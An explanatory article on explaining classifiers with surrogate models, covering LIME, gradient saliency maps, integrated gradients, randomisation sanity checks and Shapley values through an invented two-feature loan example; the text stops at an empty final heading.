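# Explaining a classifier by approximating it with linear models or decision trees

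## What does it mean to approximate a classifier with a simpler model?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and non-spam, and a bank's credit model sorts loan applicants into approved and rejected. The program works from features, which are recorded facts about a case, such as an applicant's income, how often a word occurs in an email, or the brightness of a pixel. In machine learning, a training procedure finds the rule that leads from features to class, instead of a person writing it. The procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large collection of past cases whose correct classes, called labels, are known.

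Most classifiers first compute a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of one of the classes, and then apply a cut-off. The inputs whose score equals the cut-off form the decision boundary, which separates the applicants the bank lends to from those it turns down.

Trained classifiers are often too complicated for people to understand. A common response is to fit a second, much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour and show people that model instead. The simpler model is called a surrogate, and the classifier it approximates is called the target classifier. Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate explains anything.

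### A loan classifier

Take an invented loan classifier with two features, income in tens of thousands and savings in thousands. Its score is

f = s(4(income − 3)) × s(4(savings − 2))

where s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from almost 0 when z is very negative, through 0.5 at z = 0, to almost 1 when z is large. The classifier approves the loan when f is at least 0.5.

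Applicant A earns 50,000 and has 4,000 in savings, so income is 5 and savings is 4. Both terms equal s(8), which is about 0.9997, and their product is 0.9993, so A gets the loan. Because the formula multiplies the terms, a low value for either one leads to rejection. With savings of only 1,000, A's score would drop to 0.018, and no income would be high enough to get the loan approved. The classifier therefore requires both enough income (a little over 30,000) and enough savings (a little over 2,000). On a graph with income along the bottom and savings up the side, the decision boundary is an L with a rounded corner.

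Anyone can read those criteria off the formula because it has only four parameters, each with one function. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes large classifiers, by contrast, as having internal states made up of millions of interdependent values. A neural network passes its input through many layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between them, so the effect of any one parameter depends on many others.

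A neuron (one of the intermediate values) often doesn't stand for a single recognisable idea. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. This may be partly because there are too few neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that if a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must represent more than one. But a shortage of neurons can't be the only cause, since the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports the same mixing in networks with neurons to spare. Whatever the cause, someone with a complete printout of a bank's neural network would not find "savings above 2,000" written anywhere in it.

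### The surrogate

Write f for the target classifier and g for the surrogate. Finding g is an optimisation problem:

choose g from G to minimise  E[loss(f(x), g(x))] + λ · Ω(g),  with x drawn from D

The first term is the expected error of the imitation and the second is a penalty for complexity. This general form comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the widely used method LIME. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) writes the error as an average over a distribution of inputs and shows that eight popular explanation methods all minimise some version of it.

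G is the set of models of a kind that counts as simple. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) found only a few such kinds recognised in the literature: decision trees, rules and linear models. The choice of G matters because if it contains only models with a straight decision boundary, none of them can reproduce the loan classifier's L-shaped boundary, however well they are fitted.

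The loss measures how far apart f and g are on a single input. It can compare decisions, counting 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, or it can compare scores, typically by squaring the difference. Comparing decisions loses information. Burger (2026) notes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", so a surrogate fitted to decisions alone cannot distinguish applicant A from someone who barely passed.

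D is the domain of the approximation, the set or distribution of inputs over which g is supposed to match f, and E is an average over inputs drawn from D. D could be everyone who applied last year, or a set of imaginary applicants who differ slightly from A. Inputs that are never drawn from D have no influence on g, so g can be arbitrarily wrong on them. Han and colleagues formalised this by proving that however well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its error is at least as large as the gap between f and the closest model in G. That gap is zero only when f is already simple. They conclude that looking for the "best" explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood is futile.

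One could minimise the largest error anywhere in the domain instead of the average error. Rao (2025) suggests in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that this stricter standard suits safety-critical uses, where a guarantee has to cover every input.

Finally, Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for example by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The formula needs this term because even a model of a simple kind can be complicated. Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, give the example of a decision tree a hundred levels deep, which would not be interpretable. The number λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for one fewer weight in a linear model or question in a tree. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues don't use λ to make this trade-off and instead set a fixed limit on how many words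 or image patches can have a non-zero weight.

### Imitating the classifier, not the world

The formula doesn't use the true labels, so a surrogate describes the classifier, including its mistakes. If a bank instead trained a small decision tree on its records of who repaid, the result might be a good lending model, but it would describe borrowers. The same software can produce both kinds of model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, observe that methods for learning optimal trees or rule lists yield surrogates when the labels are replaced with the target classifier's outputs. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, calls surrogates models of models.

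*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) shows how much it can matter whether a simple model is trained on a classifier's outputs or on real outcomes. The Chicago Police Department had published data behind a score for the risk that a person would be involved in a shooting. The data contained 16 features, but the department said the score used only eight of them. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of readable model twice, once to predict the risk scores and once to predict what actually happened. The model trained on the scores gave no importance to the eight unused features, consistent with the department's account, but the model trained on outcomes gave them some. An auditor who trained only on outcomes and presented the result as an explanation of the score would have listed features that the score did not use.

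Because the target is the classifier, the yardstick has to be agreement with the classifier as well. Fidelity is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the target classifier:

fidelity = (number of test inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of test inputs)

*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses this version for decisions and measures it on inputs held back from the fitting. For scores, the usual measure is the average squared difference between the two models' scores, where lower is better. A good average can hide a bad fit near the case someone asked about.

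A simpler model's fidelity (how well it matches the classifier) can easily differ from its accuracy (how well it matches the truth). Bastani and colleagues trained neural networks to identify the origin of wines, then extracted a decision tree from each. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.795 against the truth. The trees scored 0.755 against the truth but 0.913 against the networks. Both were mediocre at identifying the wines' origin, but the trees approximated the networks fairly well, which is all that matters for explaining the networks.

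### Local, global, and what the fitter can see

A global surrogate approximates the classifier across all inputs, while a local surrogate does so only near one case, usually the one whose decision somebody wants explained. In the loan example, consider an applicant who earns 60,000 and has savings of 2,100. People like this applicant earn enough that only savings affect the outcome, so "approve if savings are at least 2,000" is a good local surrogate, though it would be a poor global one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth over differences in how the classifier behaves for different groups of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that features which matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

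How one fits the simpler model also depends on one's access to the classifier. LIME and the trees of Bastani and colleagues need only black-box access, which means being able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. Computing it exactly normally requires access to the classifier's internals.

Tan and colleagues had less to work with than either, only a fixed table of people and scores, with no way to submit anyone new. When they tried to imitate COMPAS, a proprietary score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, none of their models got its typical error below 2 points, not even a random forest (a collection of trees far too large to read). A statistical test indicated that the table probably lacked features COMPAS used, which would limit how closely any surrogate trained on it could match the scores.

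### Linear approximations and decision trees

Mittelstadt and colleagues sort the simplified models in common use into two broad classes: linear approximations, which give each feature a single weight, and decision trees, which approximate the classifier with nested yes/no questions. Either can be local or global. Some models fit neither class well, such as those in the Chicago audit, which use a separate curve for each feature, but the two classes cover much of what people use.

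There are two main ways to get the weights of a linear approximation. One is to take the gradient at the case being explained. This is well defined, but Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that it amounts to fitting a model on a domain of size zero. The other is binarisation, which LIME uses. The inputs to g record only whether each feature is on, meaning that it keeps its actual value, or off, meaning that a replacement value (the baseline) is used instead. The weight then reflects what the feature contributes compared with its baseline. The natural baseline for a word in an email is the word's absence, but the right baseline for an applicant's salary is much less obvious.

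A decision tree for the loan classifier could first test whether income is at least 30,000 and, if so, whether savings are at least 2,000. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds the decision. The tree can therefore require both conditions, as the classifier does. A linear model in income and savings can't, because it adds up the contributions of the two features. If both count in an applicant's favour, large enough savings will always make up for having no income. Mittelstadt and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of linear models, which can't represent how one feature's effect depends on another.

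### The three-way trade-off

Every class of surrogate model involves a trade-off between how simple the surrogate is, how large a domain it covers, and how accurately it matches the classifier on that domain. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat this trade-off as inherent in the approach.

Suppose applicants to the loan classifier are spread evenly over incomes from 0 to 60,000 and savings from 0 to 4,000. The one-question rule "approve if savings are at least 2,000" agrees with the classifier for more than 99.9% of applicants earning over 40,000. It agrees for only about 74% of all applicants, because it also approves people with savings but very little income. Adding the second question, whether income is at least 30,000, raises agreement across all applicants to about 99.4%. The remaining disagreement is at the rounded corner of the L, which would take more questions to capture.

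Here, one extra question was enough for near-perfect agreement. In general, close agreement can require far more added complexity, and the tradeoff between simplicity and agreement never disappears. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any explanation g significantly simpler than the model f must differ from f on some inputs. If g agreed with f everywhere, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g.

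Shrinking the domain lets a simpler model approximate the classifier closely. If the classifier's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, then within distance r of a given case, even a constant model that always returns that case's score is off by at most L times r.

Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the AI system performs well in it, the explanation is short enough for people to read, and the explanation is completely faithful to the system. Since the environment is given and nobody wants to sacrifice performance or readability, they recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the behaviour that matters for the application. They consider surrogate models a legitimate way to do this.

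That is a fair defence of approximating in general, but it doesn't justify any particular approximation, because neither theorem gives the size of the loss for a given classifier. A bank's model with twenty features might need a tree with ten leaves or ten thousand, and in practice people find out by fitting a tree and measuring the loss.

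## What does a classifier's gradient say about its decision?

The gradient consists of one number per feature, called a partial derivative and written ∂f/∂xᵢ for feature i. This number is the change in the score divided by the change in that feature alone, as the change in the feature shrinks towards zero.

At a case x₀, the gradient gives a linear surrogate:

g(x) = f(x₀) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x₀) · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

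The first-order Taylor expansion of f at the case x₀ is the case's own score plus, for each feature, the partial derivative times the change in that feature. It matches f exactly at x₀ and is the best linear approximation there, because it is the only linear model whose error becomes negligible compared with the distance from x₀ as that distance shrinks. How fast the error grows further out depends on how sharply f curves.

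### Explanation vectors

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient to explain single decisions. For a classifier that outputs the probability of a "positive" class, the explanation vector is the gradient of that probability at the case being explained. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the entry's size shows how strongly.

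Many classifiers don't output a probability. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, takes a vote among the training cases most similar to the new one. Its answer jumps from one class to another, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. For these classifiers, Baehrens and colleagues build a smooth stand-in. They let the target classifier label the training cases, and then estimate the probability of class c at a point x as

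p(c | x) = [sum of k(x − xᵢ) over the cases that f puts in class c] / [sum of k(x − xᵢ) over all cases]

where k(z) = exp(−|z|²/2σ²), so that nearby cases count for more than distant ones. They choose the width σ that makes the stand-in disagree with the target classifier as rarely as possible, and take the gradient of the stand-in. The stand-in is itself a surrogate, so its gradient is only informative about f if the stand-in fits f well.

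They first tried this on 150 iris flowers, each described by the length and width of its petals and sepals. A nearest-neighbour classifier learned to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species, with 4 mistakes on 50 test flowers. Petal size mattered most in the explanation vectors, but in opposite directions for the other two species, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single linear model for all the flowers couldn't have shown both directions, since it has only one weight for each measurement.

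The next test used a support vector machine, another classifier that doesn't directly output probabilities, on small scans of handwritten 2s and 8s. The stand-in disagreed with this classifier on only 2% of the test images. An explanation vector for an image has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image too. For some of the 2s, it showed the missing strokes of an 8. Changing the pixels step by step in that direction turned some 2s into 8s. The reverse worked less well, and some 8s never became 2s. The researchers attributed this to those images lying deep among the other 8s.

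The drug-discovery test was more demanding because chemists already knew some of the answers. The data recorded whether each of 6,512 compounds had caused mutations in a standard laboratory test. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,000 of them, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. This classifier output a probability, so they needed no stand-in. They then ranked the substructures by their average gradient over the other 4,512 compounds. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth hardly occurred in the training data. The five substructures known to counteract their effect had a mean rank of 138.

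The gradients also reflected a local exception. Epoxides, substructures containing a small ring with an oxygen atom, usually make a compound more likely to cause mutations, but toxicologists had found that they don't have this effect in steroids. For almost all the steroids with an epoxide, the gradient was just below zero.

This is good evidence that gradients can show what a classifier has learned. But it tests the classifier and the gradients together, so if the gradients had contradicted the chemists, it would have been hard to tell whether the classifier was wrong or the gradients were a poor explanation of it.

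### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to neural networks that classify photographs. They take the gradient of one class's score with respect to every pixel, which needs only a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used to adjust the parameters in training. Each colour pixel has red, green and blue values, and they keep the largest of the three gradients, ignoring the sign. They display these numbers as brightness in a saliency map. The bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most, but the map doesn't show whether the change would raise or lower it.

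Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the maps indicate where an object is by entering a competition to draw boxes around objects. They treated the most salient pixels as part of the object and the least salient as background, used a colour-based segmentation program to fill in the rest, and drew a box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is impressive for a network trained only on class labels, although the segmentation program contributed to the result. It doesn't show that the maps match what the classifier relies on, since a classifier can also use the background.

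### Saturation

The loan classifier shows what can go wrong. Applicant A (income 5, savings 4) has a score of 0.9993, and both partial derivatives there are about 0.0013. Applicant B has the same savings but an income of only 3. B's score is just under 0.5, so B narrowly misses out on the loan, and the partial derivatives there are about 1.0 for income and 0.0007 for savings. The table compares the changes that the linear model predicts with the real ones.

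| Applicant and change | Predicted change in score | Actual change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A loses all savings | −0.005 | −0.999 |
| B earns 1,000 more | +0.100 | +0.099 |
| B earns 10,000 more | +1.00 | +0.48 |
| B loses all savings | −0.003 | −0.500 |

The gradient works well for small changes, and B could learn from it that a slightly higher income would be enough. It is nearly useless for A. Savings are essential to A's approval, but A has so much more than the classifier requires that a little more or less makes no difference. This is called saturation, where the score has levelled off and the gradient is close to zero even for features that matter a lot.

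Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed that the explanation vector is zero at the centre of a cluster of similar cases, where the probability peaks. They suggested using the second derivative there, which can identify the feature that matters but not the direction. The second derivative also fails where the score is completely flat.

Mittelstadt and colleagues give an everyday example. Someone who thinks a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings won't change their mind if they learn it has three wings, since it has probably lost one. If they learn it has two, they may decide it is a fly.

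They object that a gradient is a model fitted to a domain of size zero, so it may predict little and may be unstable. Applicant A illustrates the first problem. The weight on income illustrates the second, because it is about 750 times larger at B than at A, although the two applicants differ only in income. The gradient still correctly describes what a tiny change would do, but a person asking why they got a loan usually wants to know something else.

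### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

In image classifiers, the gradient can change a lot even between pictures that look identical. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added noise too faint for a person to see and tracked the gradient of one pixel as the noise increased. It fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every version of the image correctly. They suspected that such fluctuations are why saliency maps look speckled. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

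SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(x + εⱼ), with each εⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

For photographs, *SmoothGrad* reports that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies brought little improvement. These judgments were made by eye, because nobody knew what the correct maps were. The paper also leaves open whether the speckle accurately reflects what the network does, in which case smoothing would remove real information. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of the copies have pixel values outside the valid range, which adds noise of its own.

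Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input describes the classifier in a small region rather than at a single point, much as LIME does, and one variant of LIME provably converges to the same weights. But averaging does little about saturation if the region is small. With σ = 0.5 for both features of the loan classifier (5,000 of income and 500 of savings), the averaged gradient at A is about 0.009 for each feature. This is more than six times the plain gradient, but it predicts a drop of only 0.035 if A loses all savings, because nearly all the noisy copies of A are on the plateau too. With a larger σ, more copies would reach the edge, but the average would then include applicants who are less like A.

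### Summing gradients along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation directly. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, which Sundararajan and colleagues found was usually accurate to within 5%. The results for all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

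For applicant A, take a baseline of income 1 and savings 0. Halfway along the path, the applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 2, exactly at the corner of the L-shaped boundary, where the gradients are large. About 90% of the rise in the score happens between 40% and 70% of the way. The two features contribute equally at every point, so each gets about 0.5, and together they account for the full 0.999. (With a baseline of zero income, income would get about 0.77 and savings 0.23, so the choice of baseline matters.)

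This is a much more sensible account of A's approval than two weights of 0.0013, but it doesn't predict how the score would change if a feature were removed. Savings get 0.5, but without them A would lose the whole score. As with the weights of any linear model, one number per feature can't express that the classifier requires both. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't addressed interactions between features.

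The method can reveal faults in a network. In one that predicts the activity of molecules, atoms with different neighbours received identical credit, which led to the discovery of a flaw in the network's design. In another that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" was a trigger for "yes/no".

Their main argument for the method is mathematical. Besides completeness, they require sensitivity, meaning that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must get some credit. Plain gradients violate this wherever the score is flat. They also prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs consider only a class of methods chosen in advance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024),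 in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that a method can satisfy such axioms without producing a useful explanation.

### The randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that judging saliency maps by whether they look reasonable, as people mostly had, can be misleading. It introduced two tests based on the idea that a map which explains a classifier should change if the classifier does.

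In the first test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, working back from the output layer by layer until all of them were random, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others as trained. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. They ran both tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and also ran the first on a large photograph classifier.

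Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps are particularly sharp and attractive, but they hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared them to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a classifier.

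The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the researchers included the signs of the values. When they ignored the signs, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised much of the network. With the signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same rapid fall. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the summed gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. If the baseline is black, that difference is the image itself, which remains visible whatever the gradients are.

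Later researchers accepted the principle but found problems with the tests. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) noted that an image of a digit on a black background has nothing to highlight except the digit, so a good method might produce similar maps for a trained and a random network. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, and its maps highlighted the correct photograph. They saw no reason in these results to prefer plain gradients, and suspected that the test is too easy to distinguish between methods.

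More seriously, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random, uninformative maps get close to the best possible score on the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used for photographs. This favours plain gradients, which are noisy. They also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the upper layers can't respond to it, so an accurate map should assign it no importance before or after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and checked whether the classifier's score fell most where the maps assigned most importance, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain or integrated gradients. They concluded that the randomisation test shouldn't be used to rank methods.

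Passing the test also doesn't make a surrogate accurate. The gradient at applicant A would change if the loan classifier's parameters changed, but using it to predict the classifier's output if A loses all savings still gives an error of 0.99.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the parameter test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages out noise before comparing maps. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is random, instead of comparing maps. Researchers still used the basic test in 2026, some cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it only as a complement to other measures, citing its known shortcomings. The choice of similarity measure can still decide the outcome. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomisation,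 where 1 is a perfect match, but its most important tenth of the image overlapped with the original's by only 0.109, about the level expected by chance.

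## How does a linear model of switched-on and switched-off features work?

The gradient describes tiny changes, which reveal almost nothing about applicant A. Binarisation replaces them with one large change per feature, between its baseline value (off) and its actual value (on). A row of ones and zeros, z, records which features are on. A's own application is (1, 1), and the same application with savings at the baseline is (1, 0). A program builds the input for each of many such rows, sends them all to the target classifier, and fits a linear model to the scores that come back:

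g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Here φ₀ is the surrogate's output when every feature is off, and φᵢ is the amount that switching on feature i adds to the output, regardless of which other features are on.

The features being switched can differ from the ones the classifier uses. A text classifier may work with embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words), while z records which words are present. For photographs, z usually records patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, point out that switching features off is easiest for text, because a text with a word deleted is still a text. Most image classifiers can't process an image with missing pixels, so a switched-off patch has to be covered with something. Tables are harder still, and the usual approach is to divide each numerical feature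 into ranges and count it as on if its value stays in the same range as in the case being explained.

### LIME step by step

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) can explain why a filter classed an email as spam. It first makes altered copies of the email, 5,000 by default according to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020). For each copy, it picks a random number and deletes that many of the email's distinct words, chosen at random. It then runs the filter on every copy to get its spam score.

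Next, LIME weights the copies by how close they are to the original:

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between copy and original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls. For text, D depends only on the share of distinct words that are missing. With the default width, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost all of them gets 0.0003.

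Finally, LIME chooses the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

over all the copies, where f(z) is the classifier's score for the copy. The penalty Ω is infinite if more than K words have a non-zero weight, and zero otherwise. Finding the best K words exactly would take far too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate. They select K words with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes many weights to exactly zero, and then compute the weights of those K words by ordinary least squares. On a laptop, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds. A large image network took about ten minutes per picture.

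One example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, the words with the largest weights in the surrogate included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The surrogate didn't have to be precise to be useful here, because any sizeable weight on "Posting" is a sign that the classifier will be less accurate on posts from other sources.

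Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of their method. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches explains the label. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear model. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

### How much a linear model can match

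With d features there are 2^d combinations of on and off, but the linear model has only d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and φ₀. We can choose d + 1 combinations and make g match the classifier on them, but this fixes g's output on all the others. That is 3 of 4 combinations for two features, 11 of 1,024 for ten, and 31 of about a billion for an email with thirty distinct words. The rest will match only if the classifier also adds up its features. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that somebody has to decide which combinations are important, and that different methods correspond to different choices.

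For applicant A (income 5, savings 4), the baseline is again income 1 and savings 0. The classifier's score is 0.9993 with both features on, 0.0003 with only one on, and almost zero with both off. It therefore behaves like a logical AND on these four combinations.

If the surrogate has to match the classifier's scores for A and for the two combinations that each switch off one of A's features, each feature gets a weight of about 1.0, because switching off either one removes A's whole score. The two weights add up to twice A's score, so the surrogate predicts −1 for someone at the baseline in both features, which is impossible for a probability.

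Suppose every combination counts, but each feature that is off halves the combination's weight in the fit, giving weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Least squares then gives each feature an importance of about 0.67. If each feature that is off multiplies the weight by r instead, the importance is about 1/(1 + r). This is close to 1.0 when r is close to zero and falls to 0.5 when all combinations count equally (r = 1). The importance of A's savings can therefore double or halve without any change to the classifier.

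In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, a paper on cooperative game theory, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) divide the weights by their total and treat the results as probabilities. Weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 correspond to each feature being on with probability 2/3, independently of the other. The fitted weight is then the average effect of switching a feature on. A's savings raise the score by about 1 when income is on, which is two-thirds of the time, and by nothing when it is off, so their average effect is about 0.67.

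### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

A third approach divides the score among the features. It starts with every feature off, switches them on one by one, and credits each with the change it causes. The credit depends on the order, so the approach averages over all orders. These averages are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 for sharing a group's gains among its members. If A's income is switched on first, it adds 0.0003, and savings then add 0.999. In the other order, savings add 0.0003 and income adds 0.999, so each feature gets about 0.5.

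In general, if v(S) is the classifier's score with only the features in S switched on, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

summed over every set S that doesn't contain i. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear fit of LIME's kind produces the same numbers if the weights are

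π(z) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where k is the number of features that are on and C(d, k) is the number of combinations with k on. They called the method KernelSHAP. When k is 0 or d the weight is infinite, which forces g to match the classifier exactly at the baseline and at the case itself. Programs handle this by solving for two of the unknowns beforehand or, like the software package described in *shapr* (2025), by using a large number such as a million.

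For applicant A, these two conditions set φ₀ to about 0 and make the two weights add up to 0.999. The two remaining combinations count equally in the fit and both score almost 0, so the best fit splits the 0.999 evenly between the two weights.

Lundberg and Lee explain the connection by noting that a Shapley value is a difference between averages, and that least squares produces averages. Deriving the particular formula takes some algebra. The score of a combination with k features on contributes to every feature's Shapley value. It is multiplied by (k − 1)!(d − k)!/d! for a feature that is on, and by −k!(d − k − 1)!/d! for one that is off. The gap between the two multipliers is (k − 1)!(d − k − 1)!/(d − 1)!, which is π(z) times d/(d − 1). Solving the regression under its two conditions gives the same gap. The difference between any two features' weights is therefore the same in both calculations,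 and since both sets of weights have the same total, they are identical.

These weights differ greatly from LIME's, because combinations near the baseline count as much as those near the case. With ten features, a combination with one or nine features on gets a weight of 0.1, while a combination with five on gets 0.0014. The method gives equal weight to every order in which features can be switched on, not to every combination, although Mittelstadt and colleagues describe it as weighting uniformly over all possible values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that replacing LIME's weighting with this one substantially changes how much credit features get for non-linear effects.

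An exact calculation needs all 2^d combinations, so in practice KernelSHAP samples far fewer. *shapr* draws them with probabilities proportional to π and always includes the combinations with all features on and all features off. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, KernelSHAP came closer to the true Shapley values than averaging over sampled feature orders with the same number of queries. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that KernelSHAP's estimates have both bias and variance.

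### Which weights to use

The table shows what each of the three surrogates predicts for applicant A.

| | One feature off at a time | Fit with weights 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | Shapley values | Loan classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each feature | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | none |
| Score with both on | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score with one off | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Score with both off | −1.00 | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

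The 1.0 is what A would lose without savings. The 0.5 is savings' share of the difference between A's score and the baseline applicant's, and it underestimates that loss by half. The 0.67 is an average effect over situations that resemble A's to varying degrees, and few people would think to ask for it.

Lundberg and Lee argue that everyone should use Shapley values because no other weights have three properties. First, the surrogate matches the classifier at the case being explained (LIME's 0.89 doesn't). Second, features absent from the case get no weight. Third, if the classifier changes so that a feature's effect is at least as large as before in every combination, its weight doesn't fall. Mittelstadt and colleagues hold that no weighting is better than the others a priori. Lundberg and Lee's theorem is correct, but it justifies choosing Shapley values only for people who want the weights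 to add up to the score. That requirement doesn't help predict what happens when a feature changes, as the 0.50 in the table shows.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgment. In one task, a sickness score was 0 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. Lundberg and Lee asked online workers to divide the last patient's 2 points between the symptoms. The answers agreed much better with Shapley values, which give each symptom 1, than with LIME. But curing either symptom would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5, so switching off one feature at a time gives each symptom −3. The workers had to share out a total, which is what Shapley values are designed to do, so their answers are weak evidence that people would prefer Shapley values for other purposes.

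DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, passes the difference between the case's output and the baseline's back through the network, layer by layer, without querying any combinations. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, require the contributions to add up to the total change in the output, so A's features can't both get 1.0. They would if DeepLIFT fitted only the combinations closest to the case, which is how Mittelstadt and colleagues present it. For a network that outputs the smaller of two numbers, which resembles an AND, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives all the credit to the smaller number. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this as misleading and added a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately, to get closer to Shapley values.

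### Bees, flies and spiders

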